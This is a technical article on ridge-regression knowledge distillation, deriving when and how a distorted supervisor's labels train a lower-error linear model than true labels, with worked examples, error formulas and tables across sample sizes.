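# Optimal Weak Supervisors in Ridge-Regression Distillation: When Altered Labels Train a Better Model than True Ones

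## Training one linear model on another model's labels

Knowledge distillation trains a new machine-learning model to reproduce the outputs of an existing one. Those outputs serve as the training labels. In ordinary supervised training, the labels come from measurements or human annotators, such as a recorded temperature or a person's classification of a photograph.

Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, gave the method its name and credited Rich Caruana and his collaborators with an earlier version. A large network, or an average over several, often takes too much computation to run for many users, so they trained a smaller one to imitate it. On MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, their large network made 67 test errors and a smaller one, trained in the ordinary way, made 146. When they also trained the smaller network to match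 the large network's outputs, it made 74.

In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI (2023) reversed the usual arrangement, in which the better model supplies the labels. They finetuned large language models on labels from much smaller ones, as a stand-in for a future in which people must supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. The large models were consistently more accurate than the small models that had labelled their data, but less accurate than the same large models trained on true labels.

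That shortfall is avoidable in linear regression when there are fewer samples than features and the features have unequal variances. Under those conditions, a model trained on a supervisor's labels can have lower error than one trained on the true labels. Ildiz, Gozeten and colleagues showed this in *High-dimensional Analysis of Knowledge Distillation* (2024), which they presented at the International Conference on Learning Representations in Singapore in April 2025. They also derived exactly which supervisor minimises the trained model's error. The best supervisor exaggerates the true function in some directions and understates it in others.

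### Linear regression with more features than samples

Linear regression predicts a number y from a list x of p features. The prediction is a weighted sum of the features, and the weights are the model's coefficients. The analysis assumes that the world itself works this way:

y = x·β* + noise

Here β* is the list of true coefficients, x·β* is the sum of the features, each multiplied by its coefficient, and the noise has mean zero and variance σ². A sample is one pair (x, y), and n is the number of samples available for fitting.

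No model can predict the noise in a new label, so every model has an expected squared error of at least σ². A model's excess error is the amount above σ². It depends on how far the fitted coefficients are from β* and on how much the features vary, because a wrong coefficient adds little error if its feature varies little.

The feature covariance matrix records this variation, with each feature's variance on the diagonal and the covariances between pairs of features elsewhere. Correlated features make the accounting awkward, but there is a standard remedy. One can always rotate the axes of feature space so that variation along each new axis is uncorrelated with variation along the rest. These axes are the eigen-directions of the covariance, and the variance along the i-th is its eigenvalue λ_i. As Ildiz and colleagues point out, rotating the inputs and the coefficients together leaves every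 label as it was, so nothing is lost by working in the new axes from the start. If d_i is the gap between the fitted and the true coefficient in direction i, then

excess error = λ_1 d_1² + λ_2 d_2² + … + λ_p d_p²

A direction is called strong if its eigenvalue is large and weak if its eigenvalue is small. With p = 2, the inputs might form a long, thin cloud of points on a page, with variance 4 along its length and 0.25 across it. A coefficient that is off by 1 then adds 4 units of excess error in the strong direction and 0.25 in the weak one. Real problems have many more directions. The running example of Ildiz and colleagues has 500, and the model must be fitted with 200 samples. Its eigenvalues are λ_i = 1/i², so the tenth direction has a hundredth of the variance of the first.

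Least squares, the usual method, picks the coefficients with the smallest total squared error on the training data. This ordinarily gives a unique answer when there are at least as many samples as features. With only 200 samples for 500 coefficients, infinitely many coefficient vectors fit every training label exactly, forming a space of dimension p − n = 300. Choosing one of them requires another rule.

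Ridge regression chooses the coefficients that minimise the total squared error plus ρ times the sum of the squared coefficients, where ρ is the ridge penalty, which discourages large coefficients. As ρ falls to zero, the solution approaches the smallest coefficient vector that fits every training label exactly, called the minimum-norm or "ridgeless" solution. Hastie, Montanari and colleagues (2019), in *Surprises in High-Dimensional Ridgeless Least Squares Interpolation*, note that gradient descent on the squared error, the stepwise method used to train most neural networks, reaches the same solution. They also describe conditions under which a very wide network behaves during training like a linear model in its parameters, which is a large part of why theorists study such a simple estimator.

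A two-feature example shows what the rule does. Let the true coefficients be (1, 1) and let the only training sample have x = (2, 0.5), one standard deviation out in each direction of the cloud above. Without noise the label is 2.5. The true pair (1, 1) fits that label, but so do (1.25, 0) and (0, 5). The smallest pair that fits is about (1.18, 0.29), with an excess error of 0.25. The strong coefficient is somewhat too large and the weak one much too small, even though the label was perfectly correct. (A ridge penalty of 0.75 would give (1, 0.25), which is smaller still and predicts 2.125 for the training sample where the label was 2.5.)

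This error would remain even with more careful measurement. Hastie and colleagues attribute it to the minimum-norm solution always lying in the n-dimensional subspace spanned by the training inputs, so it cannot reach the rest of the p-dimensional space. The size of the error depends on the direction of the true coefficients β*. Minimum-norm fitting can be as good as any ridge fit when β* is concentrated in the strongest eigen-directions, but a well-chosen ridge penalty always does better when β* is spread without regard to them.

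### The supervisor, the target model and the truth-trained target

A supervisor in this setting is a linear model with coefficients β^s, which may differ from β*. Draw n fresh inputs and give each one the label

x·β^s + noise

The target model is the minimum-norm fit to those n pairs. Its excess error is its distance from β*, even though none of its training labels came from β*. The truth-trained target, used for comparison, is fit by the same rule to the same number of samples, but with labels x·β* + noise. Ildiz and colleagues call the supervisor a "surrogate" and the truth-trained target the "standard target model", while much of the other literature uses the terms "teacher" and "student".

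A supervisor's gain in a direction is its coefficient in that direction divided by the true coefficient. A gain above 1 amplifies the true function in that direction, and a gain below 1 shrinks it. A masked supervisor has a gain of 1 on some features and 0 on the others, so it is a natural model of a weak supervisor that lacks certain features.

The central result takes the supervisor β^s as given. Computing the best supervisor requires knowing both β* and the covariance, and anyone who knew β* could use it directly without training a model. The result therefore describes which labels suit a learner with few samples, but does not give a way to produce them. When the supervisor must itself be learned, m denotes the number of labelled samples used to train it.

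The noise rules out the most familiar explanation of why distillation helps, which is that the supervisor's labels are a less noisy version of the true ones. Hinton and colleagues argued that a large model's graded probabilities carry more information per example than the correct answer alone, and make the training signal vary less between examples. *Two Mathematical Models of Knowledge Distillation* (Xie, Schmidt and Duchi, 2026) proves a version of this for generalized linear models, which include linear regression. In its setting, the student has fewer parameters than the teacher, and training on the teacher's labels leads to the same final student as training on the true ones, but more efficiently. The gain in efficiency is proportional to the variance of the labels, and it disappears when the labels have no noise.

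Ildiz and colleagues rule out the effect of cleaner labels by giving the supervisor's labels fresh noise of the same variance σ² as the noise in the true labels. Any difference in excess error must then come from the coefficients behind the labels. This assumption is strong, because a real supervisor's outputs usually have no random noise added to them, and a practitioner who trained on them would also get any benefit of cleaner labels.

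The two theories are compatible because they apply to different amounts of data. Xie and colleagues conclude that both kinds of label lead to the same model, but they assume a loss with a single best solution, and squared error has infinitely many when there are more features than samples. Ildiz and colleagues show that a supervisor's labels can beat true ones when samples are scarce, but they also prove that this is impossible once the number of samples, n, exceeds the number of features, p. Experiments on language models are consistent with this. Xie and colleagues cite work by Busbridge and colleagues (2025) in which, given sufficient data, a student with an optimally chosen teacher did not outperform the same model trained on true labels.

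### Better than the truth-trained target, or better than the supervisor

The two-feature example shows that altered labels can train a better model than true ones. Let the strong feature take the values 2 and −2, and the weak one 0.5 and −0.5, with independent random signs, so their variances are again 4 and 0.25. The true coefficients are still (1, 1), and the target model still gets only one sample. The altered labels come from a masked supervisor, which has coefficients (1, 0) and so ignores the weak feature. Reversing both signs of an input doesn't change the fit, so there are only two cases, one where the features have the same sign and one where they have opposite signs. The table gives the excess error in each case, without label noise.

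| Training input | Truth-trained target | Target trained on the masked supervisor's labels |
|---|---|---|
| (2, 0.5) | 0.25 | 0.16 |
| (2, −0.5) | 0.69 | 0.40 |
| Average | 0.47 | 0.28 |

The masked supervisor produces the better model in both cases. The minimum-norm rule assigns most of any label to the strong direction, so the weak feature's contribution to the true label ends up mostly as an error in the strong coefficient. The masked supervisor leaves that contribution out. Adding noise of variance σ² to both sets of labels raises both averages by 0.89σ², so the difference between them does not change.

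The supervisor's excess error is 0.25 because its only mistake is omitting a coefficient of 1 in a direction with variance 0.25. The target model trained on the supervisor's labels has an average excess error of 0.28, slightly worse than the supervisor but better than the target trained on true labels.

The literature on weak supervision uses both of these comparisons, often under the single name of weak-to-strong generalization. This section is about the first, whether the target model beats the truth-trained target. Burns and colleagues report mainly on the second, whether it beats its supervisor. Their summary measure, the performance gap recovered, is the large model's improvement over its supervisor divided by the improvement that true labels would have brought. A value of 0 means the large model is no better than its supervisor, and 1 means it matches its truth-trained counterpart.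 A large model that beat that counterpart would have a value above 1. With GPT-4 as the large model and a supervisor at the level of GPT-2, ordinary finetuning on language tasks typically recovered about half of the gap, and adding a term that rewarded confident predictions raised this to nearly 80%. The image-classification test of Ildiz and colleagues also gave a value between 0 and 1.

Much of the later theory measures how much the student improves on its teacher. Zeinalpour and Najafi (2026) use this measure in *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* and explicitly distinguish it from that of Ildiz and colleagues, who measure improvement over training on the true labels. Zeinalpour and Najafi fit teacher and student by the same minimum-norm rule and add no noise to the teacher's labels. The student outperforms the teacher only for certain sample sizes, because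 it misses the signal with too few samples and can reproduce the teacher's errors with too many.

Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Improved Scaling Laws via Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Ridge Regression*, report that a student's error can shrink at the best possible rate as data grows, even where the teacher's error does not shrink at all. They contrast this with the model of Ildiz and colleagues, in which a supervisor's labels can beat clean ones but cannot change the rate at which error falls. Wu and colleagues' result looks much stronger partly because it compares the student with its teacher, which leaves open how the student would have done with true labels. A badly tuned teacher is easy to outperform, and they find that when the teacher is optimally tuned, the student cannot improve on the teacher's rate.

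Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, formalize the separation for students that learn from a weighted mixture of several supervisors. They show that beating the mixture, beating the best single supervisor and matching a student trained on clean labels are three benchmarks, none of which implies another. Their analysis also indicates that no supervisor can improve on clean labels if the learner returns the best approximation to its labels that it can represent. A learner that shrinks its coefficients does not have this limit, because errors in the supervisor's labels can partly cancel the error that shrinkage introduces.

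## How a regression with few samples distorts its labels

A minimum-norm fit recovers only part of each coefficient that generated its labels, and the rest becomes error in other directions. Both effects depend only on the eigenvalues and the number of samples, so one can compute both before choosing a supervisor. Below, b_i is the supervisor's coefficient in direction i and β_i is the true one. Setting b_i = β_i for every i gives the target trained on true labels.

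### How much of each coefficient survives

If the labels have no noise, the minimum-norm solution is Pb, the projection of the supervisor's coefficient vector b onto the n-dimensional subspace spanned by the training inputs. The projection matrix P depends on the inputs but not on the labels. Its diagonal entry P_ii is the share of b_i that the fit keeps in direction i, and an off-diagonal entry P_ij is the share of b_j that the fit wrongly assigns to direction i.

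The diagonal entries of such a projection always add up to n, so the fractions of the p coefficients that the fit keeps also add up to n. In the two-feature example, which has one sample, the fit kept on average 0.94 of the strong coefficient and 0.06 of the weak one.

To see how the budget divides in general, write the n training values of feature i as √λ_i times a list z_i of standardised values. Let K_i be the n × n matrix of inner products between the training inputs, computed with feature i left out. Matrix algebra gives

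P_ii = λ_i q_i / (1 + λ_i q_i), where q_i = z_i · K_i⁻¹ z_i

Because K_i does not involve z_i, q_i stays close to its average when there are many samples, and that average is the trace of K_i⁻¹ (the sum of its diagonal entries). Leaving out one feature among hundreds barely changes the trace, so q_i is nearly the same number in every direction. Call that number 1/τ. Then, on average,

P_ii ≈ λ_i/(λ_i + τ) = 1 − ζ_i

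This is the retained fraction, and ζ_i = τ/(λ_i + τ) is the fraction lost. The budget determines τ, which must solve

sum over i of λ_i/(λ_i + τ) = n

Ridge regression with unlimited data and a penalty of τ on the squared coefficients would shrink each coefficient by the same factor, so τ is an effective penalty. It is present even without an explicit ridge penalty, and adding one raises it further. Much of the literature calls this effect "implicit regularization".

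Suppose there are n = 100 samples and p = 500 features, with 50 strong directions of eigenvalue 1 and 450 weak directions of eigenvalue 1/26. Then τ = 0.25, so each strong direction retains 1/1.25 = 0.8 of its coefficient and each weak one retains 2/15, or about 0.13. Summed over all 500 directions, these fractions total 100, the number of samples, with 40 from the strong directions and 60 spread across the 450 weak ones.

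Han and Xu (2023), in *The distribution of Ridgeless least squares interpolators*, contrast this account with an earlier one by Peter Bartlett and others, which splits the features into a leading group and a tail. If the tail adds roughly a multiple of the identity matrix to the inner products between training inputs, it acts on the leading features like an explicit ridge penalty. In the two-level example, the 450 weak features add about 17 to the squared length of every input, which would correspond to a ridge penalty of 17 on the 50 strong ones. The approximation is rough here because the eigenvalues of the tail's contribution, which should all be near 17, range from about 5 to 37. Han and Xu object that this approach bounds the error only up to unspecified constants, whereas the equation for τ is exact to leading order.

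As n rises towards p, τ falls to zero and every retained fraction rises to 1. When n exceeds p, the fit is ordinary least squares, which loses nothing on average. The excess error is then the supervisor's own excess error plus a noise term that does not depend on the supervisor, so altered labels cannot beat true ones.

### Where the lost part goes

The target model still matches every training label exactly. In the two-level example, the fit keeps only 2/15 of a weak feature's coefficient. It reproduces the other 13/15 of that feature's contribution to the 100 labels by putting small spurious coefficients on the other features, which happen to correlate with the weak one in these samples. Those correlations do not recur in new inputs, so there the spurious coefficients only add error.

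Chance correlations are as likely to be positive as negative, so the spurious coefficients average zero, like the effect of random noise in the labels. Han and Xu make this precise by showing that the fit behaves like a much simpler estimator. In the simpler problem, one measures each direction once, with independent noise:

measurement in direction i = √λ_i b_i + √(v/n) g_i

Here g_i is a standard normal variable and v is an effective noise variance, still to be found. Ridge regression with penalty τ on these measurements gives

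fitted coefficient = (1 − ζ_i) b_i + (1 − ζ_i) √(v/(nλ_i)) g_i

The first term is the retained part of the supervisor's coefficient, and the second is the random error.

The effective noise variance v is larger than σ², the variance of the noise in the labels. Imagine adding one more sample to a model already fitted to the others. The new label differs from the model's prediction because of label noise, and also because the model has captured the supervisor imperfectly. The fit has no means of separating the two, so both disturb it. Hence v is σ² plus the target model's expected squared error in predicting the supervisor on a fresh input. The fitted coefficients above give that error in two parts:

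v = σ² + sum over i of λ_i ζ_i² b_i² + Ωv

where Ω = (1/n) × sum over i of (1 − ζ_i)²

The first sum is the signal that the fit fails to retain, and Ωv is the error from the spurious coefficients. Solving for v gives

v = (σ² + sum over i of λ_i ζ_i² b_i²)/(1 − Ω)

(Readers who check this against Ildiz and colleagues will find their version multiplied by p/n. The last line of their derivation drops that factor, but their risk formulas include it.)

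Ω lies between 0 and 1 when features outnumber samples, because the retained fractions add up to n and their squares add up to less than n. One unit of disturbance in the labels produces Ω units of error on new inputs. That error is itself a disturbance and produces another Ω² units, and so on, so the total is 1/(1 − Ω) units. In the two-level example, the squared fractions add up to 50 × 0.64 + 450 × 0.0178 = 40, so Ω = 40/100 = 0.4 and each unit of disturbance grows to 1.67 units.

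### The error of the target model

In each direction, the systematic gap between the target model's coefficient and the true one is (1 − ζ_i)b_i − β_i. The random errors have mean zero and add Ωv in total to the excess error. Substituting for v gives

excess error = sum over i of λ_i [ ((1 − ζ_i)b_i − β_i)² + (Ω/(1 − Ω)) ζ_i² b_i² ] + σ²Ω/(1 − Ω)

The first term in the brackets is the error from having the wrong average coefficient in direction i. It vanishes when b_i = β_i/(1 − ζ_i), which means the supervisor exaggerates the true coefficient by just enough to cancel the shrinkage. The second term is the error from the spurious coefficients that b_i causes. It depends on b_i but not on β_i, and is smallest when b_i = 0. The best labels therefore balance the two errors.

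The last term is the error due to label noise. It does not contain b_i, so if two sets of labels are equally noisy, the noise cannot affect which set trains the better model.

For the truth-trained target, b_i = β_i. The systematic gap is then −ζ_i β_i, the two terms in the brackets combine, and the formula reduces to

excess error = (sum over i of λ_i ζ_i² β_i² + σ²Ω)/(1 − Ω)

Ildiz and colleagues call this the "omniscient" risk estimate. Only someone who knows both the covariance and the true coefficients can calculate it.

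### Conditions under which the formula holds

The derivation so far treats several random quantities as if they were equal to their averages. Theorem 1 of Ildiz and colleagues bounds the resulting error for Gaussian features and Gaussian noise. It requires a constant M such that

- the ratio p/n and the noise variance σ² lie between 1/M and M;
- the largest eigenvalue, and the inverse of the smallest, are at most M;
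- the true and the supervisor's coefficient vectors have length at most R, with R + 1 < M.

For any tolerance ε up to 1/2, the probability that the actual excess error differs from the formula by ε or more is then at most

C p exp(−pε⁴/C)

where C depends only on M. The bound goes to zero as p grows with p/n held within its limits, but it can be very loose at moderate sizes. The theorem gives no value for C. Even if C were 1, a tolerance of 0.1 would need about 117,000 features before the bound fell below 1 and so ruled anything out. For problems with a few hundred features, the better evidence is a simulation by Ildiz and colleagues with 500 features, in which the measured errors followed the theoretical curves across a range of sample sizes.

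The proof rests on Han and Xu's result, which describes the distribution of the whole fitted coefficient vector. Earlier work had concentrated on prediction error, the distance between the fitted coefficients and the ones that generated the labels. Distillation requires the distance from the fitted coefficients to a β* that may not have generated the labels, which can also be computed from the distribution of the whole vector. Han and Xu's result applies only to functions that change at a bounded rate, but a squared distance changes faster as the distance grows. Ildiz and colleagues deal with this by showing that the fitted coefficients almost always stay within a fixed distance of the origin.

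Han and Xu prove their result for Gaussian features, and a weaker version for features built from independent, light-tailed components. The weaker version covers most true coefficient vectors instead of all of them, and it guarantees only that the probability of a large discrepancy falls roughly as the inverse sixth root of the dimension, instead of exponentially.

The limit on the inverse of the smallest eigenvalue matters more, because it excludes the spectra that Ildiz and colleagues use in much of their analysis. If λ_i = 1/i², this inverse is p², which is 250,000 when p = 500, so no constant M can bound it as p grows. For Gaussian features, Han and Xu's theorem requires only that the average of the inverse eigenvalues stay bounded, but this average is about 84,000 when p = 500 and also grows with p². The simulated example exceeds the limit on coefficient length as well. Its signal is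 λ_i β_i² = i^(−1.5), so the true coefficients increase with i, and the length of β* is about 86 at p = 500 and grows with p.

Ildiz and colleagues therefore switch to the omniscient estimate when they analyse power-law spectra, and let p go to infinity within it. The estimate is exact in the limit where p and n grow in proportion and the distributions of eigenvalues and coefficients converge. For power laws as p goes to infinity, it is an approximation that Theorem 1 does not justify, although other theorists use it the same way and the simulations agree with it.

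Cheng and Montanari (2022) supply part of the missing justification in *Dimension free ridge regression*. They prove that the truth-trained formula holds even with infinitely many features, as long as the eigenvalues have a finite sum and satisfy a condition on the size of their tail. They place no limit on the ratio between the largest and smallest eigenvalues. They consider cases with an extreme ratio the most important in practice, since high-dimensional data often have low-dimensional structure.

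Their approximation is also multiplicative, so the actual error is within a small percentage of the formula's value. This matters when the error shrinks as data accumulate, because a guarantee of accuracy to within 0.1 is useless if the excess error is 0.01. They also bound the contributions of noise and signal separately, so their result, unlike Theorem 1, does not require the noise to stay above some minimum.

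For the minimum-norm fit, Cheng and Montanari require that the smallest nonzero eigenvalue of the sample covariance not be too small compared with τ, and they give a lower bound on that eigenvalue. Their bound on the signal part also requires the sum of β_i²/λ_i to be finite. If the eigenvalues are i^(−α) and the signal λ_i β_i² is i^(−s), the sum is finite only when s > 2α + 1, so the signal must decay much faster than the eigenvalues. The simulated example of Ildiz and colleagues fails this condition, because it has α = 2 and s = 1.5, and the condition requires s > 5. Cheng and Montanari suspect that the condition is an artefact of their proof.

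Another gap is that Cheng and Montanari state their estimates for labels that come from the true coefficients. With an altered supervisor, the excess error also contains a cross term between the supervisor's mistakes and the target model's failure to fit the supervisor. Their estimate of the signal part does not include this term.

### Errors with true labels in the two-level example

The two-level spectrum avoids these difficulties. If p and n grow in proportion and the shares of strong and weak directions stay the same, the smallest eigenvalue remains 1/26. Theorem 1 excludes only the noise-free case, which is the limit of the formula as σ² goes to zero.

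The signal in direction i is λ_i β_i², the error a model would have there if it predicted zero. For a target model trained on noiseless true labels, the error per unit of signal is ζ_i²/(1 − Ω). In a strong direction this is 0.2²/0.6 = 0.067, so the model captures over 93% of the signal. In a weak direction it is (13/15)²/0.6 = 1.252, which is worse than the error of 1 from predicting zero.

The excess over 1 comes from the spurious coefficients. The target retains 2/15 of each weak coefficient, which reduces the error in that direction from 1 to 0.751. But fitting the rest of the labels also gives it spurious coefficients, which add 0.501 to the error, more than the reduction. In a strong direction, the lost part of the signal contributes 0.04 and the spurious coefficients contribute 0.027, which is small compared with the benefit of retaining most of the signal.

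Weak directions can therefore cause most of the error while contributing little to the true function. If they hold a tenth of the total signal and the strong directions hold the rest, the weak directions cause about two thirds of the error in the target trained on true labels.

The balance changes with the number of samples. The table applies the same formulas to the same 500 features.

| Samples n | τ | Retained, strong | Retained, weak | Ω | Error per unit of strong signal | Error per unit of weak signal | Error per unit of noise variance |
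|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.76 | 0.57 | 0.05 | 0.34 | 0.285 | 1.379 | 0.52 |
| 100 | 0.25 | 0.80 | 0.13 | 0.40 | 0.067 | 1.252 | 0.67 |
| 200 | 0.074 | 0.93 | 0.34 | 0.48 | 0.009 | 0.832 | 0.92 |
| 400 | 0.011 | 0.99 | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.001 | 0.250 | 4.13 |

The error per unit of weak signal drops below 1 at about 156 samples, and beyond that the true labels help more than they hurt in the weak directions. The error from label noise, by contrast, increases with n. It becomes very large as n approaches p, because Ω approaches 1 and almost all of each disturbance feeds back. The literature on "double descent" describes this peak in test error.

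If the model with 100 samples is trained on the true labels, setting its weak coefficients to zero afterward raises the error per unit of weak signal from 1.25 to 1.40. Spurious coefficients in the strong directions, where the fit responds most to the labels, cause 0.40 of the 0.50 units of damage. Deleting the weak coefficients leaves that 0.40 in place and discards the little the model had learned about the weak signal. Lowering the error to 1 requires removing the weak features' contribution from the labels before training.

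## The labels that minimise the target model's error

In the error formula, each of the supervisor's coefficients appears only in the term for its own direction. The best supervisor can therefore be found one direction at a time. Write g_i for the gain b_i/β_i. Apart from label noise, direction i then contributes its signal λ_i β_i² multiplied by

((1 − ζ_i) g_i − 1)² + (Ω/(1 − Ω)) ζ_i² g_i²

This is a quadratic in g_i, and setting its derivative to zero gives

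g_i = (1 − ζ_i) / ((1 − ζ_i)² + (Ω/(1 − Ω)) ζ_i²)

Ildiz and colleagues derive this gain and note that it depends only on the eigenvalues and the number of samples. The same gains are therefore best for every true function and at every noise level, as long as the supervisor's labels are as noisy as the true ones. The supervisor still depends on β*, because its coefficients are the true coefficients multiplied by the gains.

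With the best gain, the error per unit of signal is 1 − (1 − ζ_i)g_i, the fraction by which the target's average coefficient falls short of the true one. This fraction is always below 1, so no direction's signal does more harm than good. With true labels, a signal can be harmful, as the weak signal was in the two-level example with 100 samples.

The best gains in that example are 1.2 in the strong directions and 9/35, or about 0.26, in the weak ones. The table compares the error per unit of signal under these gains, under true labels, and under labels exaggerated enough to cancel the shrinkage completely.

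| Direction and labels | Gain | Error from the wrong average coefficient | Error from spurious coefficients | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong, true labels | 1 | 0.040 | 0.027 | 0.067 |
| Strong, best labels | 1.2 | 0.002 | 0.038 | 0.040 |
| Strong, shrinkage cancelled | 1.25 | 0 | 0.042 | 0.042 |
| Weak, true labels | 1 | 0.751 | 0.501 | 1.252 |
| Weak, best labels | 0.26 | 0.933 | 0.033 | 0.966 |
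| Weak, shrinkage cancelled | 7.5 | 0 | 28.2 | 28.2 |

Cancelling the shrinkage is nearly ideal in the strong directions but very harmful in the weak ones. A weak coefficient in the labels would have to be 7.5 times too large for the model to learn the right value, and the part lost to shrinkage would overwhelm everything else the model had learned. The best labels therefore leave out most of the signal in the weak directions.

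Suppose the strong directions hold 80% of the signal and the total signal is 1. Without label noise, the best labels reduce the target's excess error by about a quarter, from 0.304 to 0.225. Nearly three quarters of the reduction comes from shrinking the weak coefficients. With true labels, the model would need about 148 samples instead of 100 to reach 0.225. Label noise would add 0.67σ² to both errors, making the relative improvement smaller.

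The supervisor can miss these gains and still improve on the true labels. The error in each direction rises symmetrically on either side of the best gain g_i, so any gain between 1 and 2g_i − 1 gives a lower error than the true labels do. That range is 1 to 1.4 in the strong directions and about −0.49 to 1 in the weak ones. The weak range includes zero, so dropping the weak features entirely would also help here. But changing a gain in the wrong direction increases the error. Shrinking the strong coefficients by 20%, for example, would raise the error per unit of strong signal from 0.067 to 0.147.

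The two-feature example with a single training sample provides a check without any large-sample approximation, because one can average its error exactly over the two possible inputs. The best supervisor has coefficients of about 1.06 and 0.07, while the true ones are both 1. Its target has an average excess error of 0.26, compared with 0.47 for the truth-trained target and 0.28 for the masked supervisor's target.

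### When the best supervisor exaggerates

Start from the true labels and raise one gain slightly above 1. The error from the wrong average coefficient falls at a rate proportional to (1 − ζ_i)ζ_i, and the error from spurious coefficients rises at a rate proportional to ζ_i²Ω/(1 − Ω). Raising the gain is worthwhile when

(1 − ζ_i)/ζ_i > Ω/(1 − Ω)

which is the same as 1 − ζ_i > Ω. The best supervisor amplifies the true coefficient exactly when the retained fraction exceeds Ω, and shrinks it when the retained fraction is below Ω.

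Here Ω is the sum of the squared retained fractions divided by n. Since the retained fractions add up to n, Ω is their average, with each direction weighted by its own retained fraction. In the two-level example, the strong directions have a retained fraction of 0.8 and 40% of the weight, and the weak ones have a retained fraction of 2/15 and 60% of the weight, so Ω is 0.4.

An average lies strictly between the smallest and largest values unless they are all equal, so whenever the eigenvalues differ, there are some directions to amplify and others to shrink. Ildiz and colleagues conclude that the true function is the best supervisor only if every eigenvalue is the same. Strictly, their conclusion also requires the true function to have some signal in a direction whose retained fraction differs from Ω, because a gain has no effect where the true coefficient is zero.

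### The largest gain falls in the middle of the spectrum

The strongest directions need almost no amplification. A direction that retains 99% of its coefficient has very little shrinkage to correct, so its best gain is close to 1.01. As the retained fraction falls, the best gain rises to correct the greater shrinkage, until the error from spurious coefficients outweighs the benefit of that correction.

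To find the turning point, write r for the retained fraction and divide the top and bottom of the gain formula by r. The denominator becomes

(r² − 2Ωr + Ω) / ((1 − Ω)r)

and it is smallest when r = √Ω. The gain there is

(1 + √Ω)/(2√Ω)

Below the turning point, the gain falls as r decreases, passing through 1 at r = Ω. In the weakest directions it is roughly r(1 − Ω)/Ω. The supervisor's coefficient there is a very small fraction of the true one, but it is nonzero and has the same sign.

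A small Ω therefore allows a large gain. For eigenvalues i^(−α) and infinitely many directions, Ildiz and colleagues show that Ω approaches 1 − 1/α as n grows. The largest possible gain is then about 1.08 when α = 4, 1.21 when α = 2, and 2.16 when α = 1.1. When the eigenvalues decay slowly, many directions of moderate strength must be estimated from a limited number of samples, and these directions benefit most from exaggeration.

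The paper's main figure uses the running example, with 500 features, 200 samples and eigenvalues i^(−2). It plots the best supervisor's coefficients alongside the true ones, which rise slowly from 1 in the first direction to 4.7 in the last. The supervisor's coefficients match the true ones at first, then rise above them, and finally fall far below.

Solving the equation for τ in this setting gives Ω ≈ 0.61. The best gain is 1.004 in the tenth direction, peaks at about 1.14 near the 84th, and drops below 1 after the 126th. In the last direction it is 0.07, which shrinks the true coefficient of 4.7 to about 0.33. Ildiz and colleagues derive an approximation for where the gain crosses 1 when there are infinitely many features. With α = 2, the crossing is at 2n/π, or about 127 when n = 200, so the approximation is accurate even with 500 features.

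A companion plot of test error against the number of samples shows that the target model has a lower error throughout when trained on the best supervisor's labels than when trained on the true ones. At n = 200 and without label noise, the formulas give errors of about 0.083 and 0.119 respectively, a reduction of 30%.

### How the best labels change with more data

Both the gains and the benefit depend on the number of samples. The next table uses the two-level spectrum again, with 80% of the signal in the strong directions and no label noise.

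| Samples n | Best gain, strong | Best gain, weak | Error with true labels | Error with the best labels | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1.35 | 0.10 | 0.503 | 0.385 | 24% |
| 100 | 1.20 | 0.26 | 0.304 | 0.225 | 26% |
| 200 | 1.07 | 0.66 | 0.174 | 0.159 | 9% |
| 400 | 1.01 | 0.96 | 0.051 | 0.050 | 0.6% |

With 50 samples, the best supervisor keeps only a tenth of each weak coefficient, but with 400 its coefficients are almost equal to the true ones. The right amount of distortion therefore depends on the training set as well as the features. With 400 samples, a supervisor designed for 50 would train a worse model than true labels would, because its gain in the weak directions is 0.10 and only gains between about 0.93 and 1 improve on true labels.

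In this table, the reduction is largest when the model has enough data to learn the strong directions but too little to learn the weak ones. It is smaller at the smallest sample size, 50, because the model retains only 57% of each strong coefficient, and amplification cannot recover all of the rest without adding large spurious coefficients.

### A supervisor that triples the true coefficients

The gains so far have been modest, but they can be large. For example, with 50 strong directions of eigenvalue 1, 4,000 weak directions of eigenvalue 4/49 (about 0.08), and n = 90 samples, the effective penalty is τ = 4. Each strong direction retains 0.2 of its coefficient and each weak one 0.02. These fractions sum to 10 + 80 = 90, which equals n as required. Their squares sum to 3.6, so Ω = 3.6/90 = 0.04.

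Let the strong directions hold all the signal. Their retained fraction of 0.2 equals √Ω, so they have the largest gain possible at this value of Ω:

(1 + 0.2)/(2 × 0.2) = 3

The best supervisor triples every true coefficient, which makes it a very poor predictor. Each coefficient is off by twice its true value, so the supervisor's excess error is 2² = 4 per unit of signal, four times that of a model that always predicts zero. Yet the target model trained on its labels has an error of 0.40, compared with 0.667 for one trained on the true labels.

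True labels leave the target's average coefficient at a fifth of its proper size. Tripling the labels raises it to three fifths. The error from the wrong average coefficient falls from 0.64 to 0.16, while the error from spurious coefficients rises from 0.027 to 0.24. Multiplying the labels by 5 would fully correct the average coefficient, but the spurious coefficients would bring the total error back to 0.667.

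Li and Cai describe the general principle that, for any learner whose output is linear in its labels, a supervisor's value depends on its error after the learner has transformed that error. Here the supervisor's error is +2 times the true coefficient. The learner passes on a fifth of that, or +0.4 times the coefficient, which offsets half of its own shortfall of 0.8. Ranking supervisors by their accuracy would rule this one out, even though it improves the learner.

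The best supervisor can also be more accurate than its target. In the two-level example with 100 samples, the supervisor's excess error is 0.142, compared with 0.225 for the target trained on its labels.

### Rescaling the trained model instead

An obvious objection to the tripling example is that, if the trained model's coefficients are too small, one could train on the true labels and multiply the coefficients afterwards.

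Without label noise, tripling the fitted coefficients after training works just as well in that example as tripling the labels before it, because the minimum-norm fit is linear in the labels. The same holds for any supervisor with the same gain in every direction that contains signal. The example shows that a very inaccurate supervisor can be an excellent one, but not that altered labels are necessary.

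When the labels are noisy, multiplying the fitted coefficients by 3 no longer works as well as training on the supervisor's labels, because it also triples the errors that noise has put into the coefficients. The supervisor in the theory triples only the signal and adds fresh noise of the original size. If the noise variance equals the total signal, the target model trained on true labels has an error of 0.708. Multiplying its coefficients by the best single factor, about 1.85, reduces the error to 0.631, while training on the tripling supervisor's labels reduces it to 0.442.

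This advantage comes partly from assuming that the supervisor's labels are no noisier than the true ones. Labels with three times the signal and the same noise have nine times the ratio of signal variance to noise variance. If the supervisor tripled the noise too, its labels would help no more than rescaling would.

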